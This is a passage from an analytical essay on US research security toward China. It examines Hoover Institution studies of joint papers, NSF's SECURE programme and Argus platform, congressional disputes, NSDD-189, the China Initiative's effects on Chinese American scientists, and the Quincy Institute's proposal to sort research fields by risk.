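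Another set of criticisms, from COGR, an association of American research universities, concerns *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), which Stoff co-wrote after his reports with Tiffert. That study linked $943.5 million in US government funding to research involving Chinese defence laboratories, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026). COGR reported concerns that joint papers don't accurately show how deep a collaboration was, or even whether a meaningful one existed. Papers also take a long time to appear, so an author may have moved to a defence-linked institution after doing the research.

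Both criticisms also apply to the Hoover reports. The search that Texas A&M ran for *Eyes Wide Open* required only that a paper list CASIA and an American institution among its research organisations. A paper could have met that condition because one visiting scholar gave both addresses, even if no American colleague took part.

Some of the 19 CNKI articles that Stoff and Tiffert counted as clearly supporting the police and surveillance are also doubtful examples. One is about detecting birds' nests on railway power lines, and two are about aligning images of lungs. The lung papers qualified because they had authors at a military hospital and at a company that grew out of a police research institute. The 72 papers with defence ties also include several from military hospitals and medical schools. These connections are real, but they are better evidence of how many organisations the Chinese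 state runs than of surveillance.

A joint paper shows that researchers were willing to link their names and institutions publicly, which is reason enough to ask questions. Proving that technology was transferred would take other evidence, such as a patent, a product or shared software that can be traced to the joint work. That evidence would also have to show that the Chinese side gained something it could not have got from the published paper, such as practical skills or early access to data. Stoff and Tiffert came closest to this with Tan's companies, where they could compare the papers with product descriptions and shareholdings.

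Others have since used similar methods. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, counted about 1,400 papers from two years that acknowledged Defense Department support and had Chinese partners. Just over half of them had ties to China's defence sector. The Human Rights Foundation helped produce a report on 3,000 papers that two Chinese AI laboratories linked to surveillance wrote with Western universities and other partners. These totals are hard to compare with Hoover's because the studies covered different institutions and years and used different tests for a military or police connection.

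Counts are more useful for following one set of institutions over time. Murphy found that joint papers between the seven universities and American institutions rose for six years, then began to fall in 2019. He thought the decline had policy or institutional causes because it affected most fields. CSET's *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* reports that Defense Department researchers had never written many papers with the seven universities and wrote even fewer after 2019. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the turning point for US-Chinese research generally in the same year.

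The survey in *Global Engagement* ended in March 2019, so it covered collaboration near its peak. When Stoff and Tiffert wrote in 2020 that "too little has changed", American scientists were already publishing less with the seven universities. Some had probably begun to collaborate less before 2019, since a joint paper can take a year or more to appear.

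## The SECURE programme and the dispute over open research

In March 2023 Tiffert asked Congress for permanent funding for an organisation to help universities judge foreign partners. In July 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a five-year, $67 million version of this, called Safeguarding the Entire Community of the US Research Ecosystem (SECURE). Rebecca Keiser (2026), NSF's chief of research security, traces the programme in *Protecting American Innovation* to Section 10338 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

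NSF made two awards, according to the Hoover Institution. The University of Washington received $50 million for the SECURE Center, which trains people and gives universities, non-profit institutes and small companies a place to share information. Texas A&M University received $17 million for SECURE Analytics, which collects data and builds software. NSF had invested about $75 million in total by June 2026, according to *Upcoming webinar of interest* (Cimmer, 2026).

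The Center has five regional branches and asks university administrators to help design the tools they will use. *NSF SECURE*, an October 2024 slide presentation by Nichols, Gamache and Haselkorn, reports that one group in the Southwest asked first for ways to assess foreign collaborations and second for information on threats, including a "book of horror stories".

Tiffert leads Hoover's share of the programme. He is also co-principal investigator of SECURE Analytics under Kevin Gamache, his co-author in *Global Engagement*. He joined the Center's team of subject experts as well. Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director, chairs the advisory board of SECURE Analytics.

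### What a university could look up

SECURE Analytics combines scientific publications, patents, company records and government policy documents in several languages. It also collects foreign governments' plans for industry and for recruiting skilled workers. Its main product is Argus, a search platform that should let approved users at universities look up a possible partner's research priorities, co-authors and professional connections. The team keeps a more detailed version for its own reports.

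Stoff and Tiffert did much of this by hand for *Eyes Wide Open*. At a Stanford panel in November 2024, Tiffert said he wanted data on individual laboratories and scientists, so that researchers could weigh the risks and still make their own choices. He said they had been "operating in the dark" and then taking the blame for what happened. Argus could save a small college weeks of work in Chinese sources. But it will depend on the same kinds of records as the Hoover reports, so it will share their limits.

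The team showed an early version at a Texas A&M conference in 2025. That December the company Finch AI joined to add language processing and software agents, according to NSF SECURE Analytics' *National Science Foundation's SECURE Analytics Initiative Expands to Include Innovative AI Partner* (2025). By then the team planned to offer a basic, low-cost version with optional extras. In July 2026 Keiser told Congress that the first release was due that month, but it is unclear whether it came out on time.

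### A request to stop the money

By then the programme had survived a challenge from Congress. In March 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), asked NSF to pause SECURE's funding while it reviewed the universities involved. He listed a dozen examples of research that staff at Washington and Texas A&M had published with Chinese partners, many of them tied to defence.

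Some of the examples are serious. Researchers at both universities had published with a Beijing centre that belongs to China's main nuclear weapons developer and had been on the Entity List since 2020. One Washington professor had written almost 100 papers with Chinese partners, including nearly all of the Seven Sons universities. Other examples look much weaker when one reads the paper titles in Moolenaar's footnotes. He warned that a paper with a co-author from a Chinese military unit might amount to support for "operational research", but the paper is about imaging blocked heart arteries. He connected another paper, on dental ceramics, with a laboratory that works on fighter engines and armour-piercing materials.

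Moolenaar did not link any of the papers to SECURE's staff or complain about Hoover's research. For one example, he even relied on a database from Parallax Advanced Research, a partner in SECURE Analytics. His list shows that the two universities had not controlled their own professors' collaborations. That failure is embarrassing for institutions that advise others, and it is also a fair argument for giving universities better tools.

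Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, and Grace Meng, who chairs the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, defended the programme in a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published in April. They praised its reliance on data and warned against policies with "chilling effects" on Asian American communities. They did not discuss Moolenaar's examples.

NSF does not seem to have paused anything. Keiser described both parts of SECURE as active when she testified before Moolenaar's committee in July. In November 2026 Texas A&M's RISC Institute still listed SECURE Analytics among its projects, and the Hoover Institution still featured it on its China programme's page. Neither page gives Tiffert's current role. He was co-editing the programme's studies in mid-2025 and probably still leads Hoover's part of the work, since there is no sign of a successor.

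### China's science system

The first of those studies was NSF SECURE Analytics' *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025). Tiffert and Gamache endorse it as series editors, but Tiffert may not have written the individual passages.

The study describes a system that the Chinese Communist Party now runs more directly. In 2023 the Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to plan research and bring civilian and military work together. The science ministry, which foreign scientists know best, carries out the commission's decisions. At several leading universities, including Tsinghua, Party committees have absorbed the president's office but kept its name, partly for the benefit of foreigners. Lecturers must work Party ideology into science courses, and one book provides model lessons for teaching politics in internal medicine.

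Outsiders can also see less of the system than before. The commission has no website and has officially named only three members. In January 2025 the science ministry replaced the public names of most of its departments with numbers. Some government contracting sites soon delete their notices, which removes evidence that civilian universities took on military work. This makes SECURE Analytics' work harder, because its methods depend on open sources.

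China's spending on research and development rose by 224 percent between 2012 and 2023, compared with 120 percent in the United States. But Chinese universities transfer fewer than 5 percent of their patents to industry, while American universities transfer 54 percent. Beijing wants to raise the Chinese share, and the study warns that the pressure to do so may lead Chinese partners to claim inventions from joint projects.

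The study says little about AI. It notes that Zhejiang University trained much of the talent behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and that Beijing lists generative AI among nine "future industries". It also advises foreign researchers to check the risks of Chinese AI models, which are subject to state supervision. The Hoover Institution's press summary says that AI and robotics breakthroughs reach military officials "almost immediately", but the study's main text contains no such finding.

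The study relies heavily on official documents, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what happens in laboratories. It concludes that "no corner" of Chinese science is exempt from serving the Party, but also acknowledges that many researchers find the political teaching a burdensome distraction. If researchers resent the rules and work around them, foreign partners still face a risk, though a smaller one than if researchers obeyed fully.

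The study has a separate section on recruitment abroad, since China's talent programmes now often look like ordinary headhunting and the first approach may come from a former classmate or colleague. The study also warns about partners in third countries. In 2025 the Italian Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi joined a branch institute of Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, and said he would promote its cooperation with Italy and the rest of Europe. An American working with a European laboratory could therefore be linked through it to a Chinese defence university.

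A later advisory, NSF SECURE Analytics' *PRC Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs Test US Research Security* (2026), treats China's talent recruitment programmes as part of a larger state effort that also includes industrial policy and military strength. It argues that American compliance rules have not kept up with how China recruits.

### NSDD-189 and the open zone

Much of American universities' freedom to collaborate comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration*, a 2026 Quincy Institute policy brief, Caroline Wagner and Denis Simon quote its main rules. The results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify work when national security requires control. Scientists have generally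 taken this to mean that they may work with anyone on a project that is neither classified nor under export controls.

Panellists at the Hoover Institution disagreed on 7 November 2024 about whether that is still good enough. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who leads an international space telescope team, wanted no radical change. He thought any student admitted to Stanford, whatever their nationality, should be free to join any research in a willing adviser's laboratory. He had built satellite instruments under export controls, and said researchers could restrict access to the controlled parts and leave the basic science open.

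Zhenan Bao, a Stanford chemical engineer, liked the directive because it was clear. She could follow a decision tree to find out whether her work was fundamental research. She had struggled to follow vaguer rules. One grant required her to report visitors with "malign intentions", and she had no idea what that meant.

Tiffert said he wanted to preserve the open zone too, but he spent much of his time studying work inside it that was "one or two steps away" from uses that harmed American interests or values. Some foreign actors, he said, treated the open zone as "a pantry they can raid". Scientists who asked only whether a collaboration was legal would therefore "invite heavy handed intervention". He wanted them also to consider the partner and the likely uses, and to go ahead with safeguards where they could.

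His example was a recent paper in the biology journal *Cell*. Its authors had said they would not submit the data the journal normally requires, because China's data security laws covered it. *Cell* published the paper anyway. Tiffert asked why a journal should lower its standards for China when it probably would not do so for anyone else. He did not identify the paper, and journals do make allowances for other legally protected data, such as patients' records. Still, it is a good example of a problem that NSDD-189 can't solve, because the directive keeps the American side open but can't make the other side share.

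Michelson replied that anyone judging whether research was two steps from a harmful use had to examine it in fine detail. He complained that people in Washington heard the word "quantum" and thought of national security. Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the two men disagreed less than they seemed to. He compared open research to free speech, which a democracy protects while still punishing someone who shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre.

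They also disagreed about who should decide. Steven Koonin, a Hoover fellow and former provost of Caltech, said from the audience that the funding agencies should, and that controlled research did not belong on a campus. Bao agreed. Tiffert warned that agencies might misclassify a great deal of open research, because they understood the science but perhaps not the risks. In the transcript, he then says that he would trust the Department of Energy's science office more than the FBI, and that officials see a wider context than researchers do. Those lines answer his own objection, so they are probably Koonin's.

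Tiffert offered no test for deciding when research is too close to a harmful use, so his standard has some of the vagueness that Bao complained of. A researcher can prove that she obeyed an export rule much more easily than she can prove that she was a good citizen of science. His prediction that Washington would step in has held up better, though that doesn't prove that it needed to. NSF began screening grant proposals for national security concerns in the 2025 budget year, starting with quantum information science. In July 2026 it announced that from the 2027 budget year it intends to ban the use of its money for collaboration with organisations on restricted lists, even though most NSF research is fundamental.

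### The harm done by the China Initiative

Chinese American scientists had already been through one heavy-handed intervention, the China Initiative. The Justice Department ran it from 2018 to 2022 to combat economic espionage, but it also led to charges against academics over their ties to China. Bao told the panel that FBI agents had visited colleagues and graduate students unannounced, including students of Chinese descent who were born in the United States. She said people on campus had told some of her colleagues to go back to their country.

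Huang is also president of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which surveyed Chinese American faculty in 2021. By his account, between 70 and 80 percent said they were afraid of doing science in the United States. Many scientists avoided applying for federal grants because a mistake on a form might lead to an investigation. He also cited a study that found the productivity of American life scientists fell by up to 11 percent after the campaign began, with the largest declines among the most productive.

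Huang gave these figures from memory. An advocacy group's survey may attract people who already have a grievance, and he did not explain how the productivity study separated the campaign's effects from those of the pandemic. But the fear he described matches what Bao and Michelson had seen among their colleagues. The legal risk also remains. *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026), a review for university administrators, describes how recent rules have moved liability for undisclosed foreign ties towards individual researchers.

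Huang's main complaint was that the government had unfairly encouraged professors to work with China until about 2017 and then punished some of them for it. He thought prosecutors who did not understand the science fell back on race. He accepted that China under Xi Jinping posed a security problem, but wanted scientists and China specialists to work out the rules.

Tiffert largely agreed. He said policymakers had woken "in a panic" to problems they had long neglected, and had "overcorrected and caused harm". He also said the people running SECURE would have to earn back the trust of Asian Americans. In June 2023, his project had already held an event on rights and research with Huang's organisation and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American group.

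His explanation was that officials had acted without enough knowledge, which SECURE is meant to supply. That knowledge might prevent some false suspicions, but it would not stop a prosecutor from applying new rules to old conduct. A database that covers individuals could also create suspicions if people read a shared byline as evidence of disloyalty. Tiffert told the panel that SECURE Analytics was not aimed at any one country. Of its first three published advisories, two are about China and one is about Iran.

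### Smart openness

Wagner and Simon propose to sort research by field. They argue that collaboration with China has fallen sharply since 2017, even in subjects with no military use, because the government tells scientists what it will punish without ever telling them what is safe. Wagner was on the SECURE Center's evaluation team in 2024.

They would rate each field by the kind of harm it could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. If all three risks are low, the field is green and NSDD-189 applies in full. Pure mathematics, astronomy and climate science would be green. If one risk is elevated, the field is yellow, and researchers would register their projects and consult their university's security staff. A field is red if two risks are high or the possible harm is catastrophic. Panels of scientists would decide the ratings and review them every year.

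This would give Bao the kind of clear answer she wanted. But Wagner and Simon provisionally put seven broad fields, including AI, in red until the panels can divide them up. They suggest that theoretical machine learning could later move to yellow or green while military targeting stays red. The seven also include applied science, where by their own figures Chinese researchers produce 56 percent of the leading work. They want Americans to work with China in the fields where it leads, yet their provisional list would close some of the fields where its lead is largest. They are also inconsistent about yellow fields, which they limit to allies in one place and open to China in another.

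Tiffert's approach starts with the partner. A mathematician at a Chinese weapons laboratory would be working in a field that the Quincy scheme marks green, but Argus should flag the laboratory. A harmless medical project could look suspicious in Argus because of a co-author's employer, as some of Moolenaar's examples did. A university would do better to check both the field and the partner.

Tiffert has said little in public about AI. At the 2024 panel he mentioned it mainly to argue that each discipline needs its own approach, because what works in AI may not suit high-energy physics, with its huge international teams.

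### Money, visas and factories

Many of Tiffert's other remarks on technology transfer concerned American failings. He told the panel that protecting research was worthwhile only if the country also paid for it. He repeated a joke that Congress had forgotten the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act, because it had authorised a lot of research money and then not provided it. He also said that postdoctoral researchers could barely live on their wages and that the United States was no longer building the large facilities that attract scientists from abroad.

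He also wanted easier immigration, as a matter of national interest as well as values, because training the world's scientists and then sending them home did not help the United States. The 2025 study makes a related point about security, reporting that 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. If a hostile climate drove more of them out, they might take more knowledge with them, adding to the losses that research security is supposed to prevent.

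Tiffert thought a good deal of technology leaked after it left the university. Inventors told him that they could not find patient investors or suitable factories at home, so they manufactured in China, where local competitors picked up the technology. Huang gave the example of A123, a battery company based on MIT research. Its American owners failed to expand production, and a Chinese company bought it at a fair price and succeeded, which no check on research partners would have prevented.

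Tiffert's own example was Tesla, which he argued China had let in so that the carmaker would train workers and help Chinese companies learn to compete with it. He thought the United States should do the same with the best Chinese technology and challenge American companies to beat it, because they would lose the world market if it were kept out. He did not say how this would fit with the warnings about Chinese data collection in a Hoover report that Matthew Johnson wrote and Tiffert co-edited.
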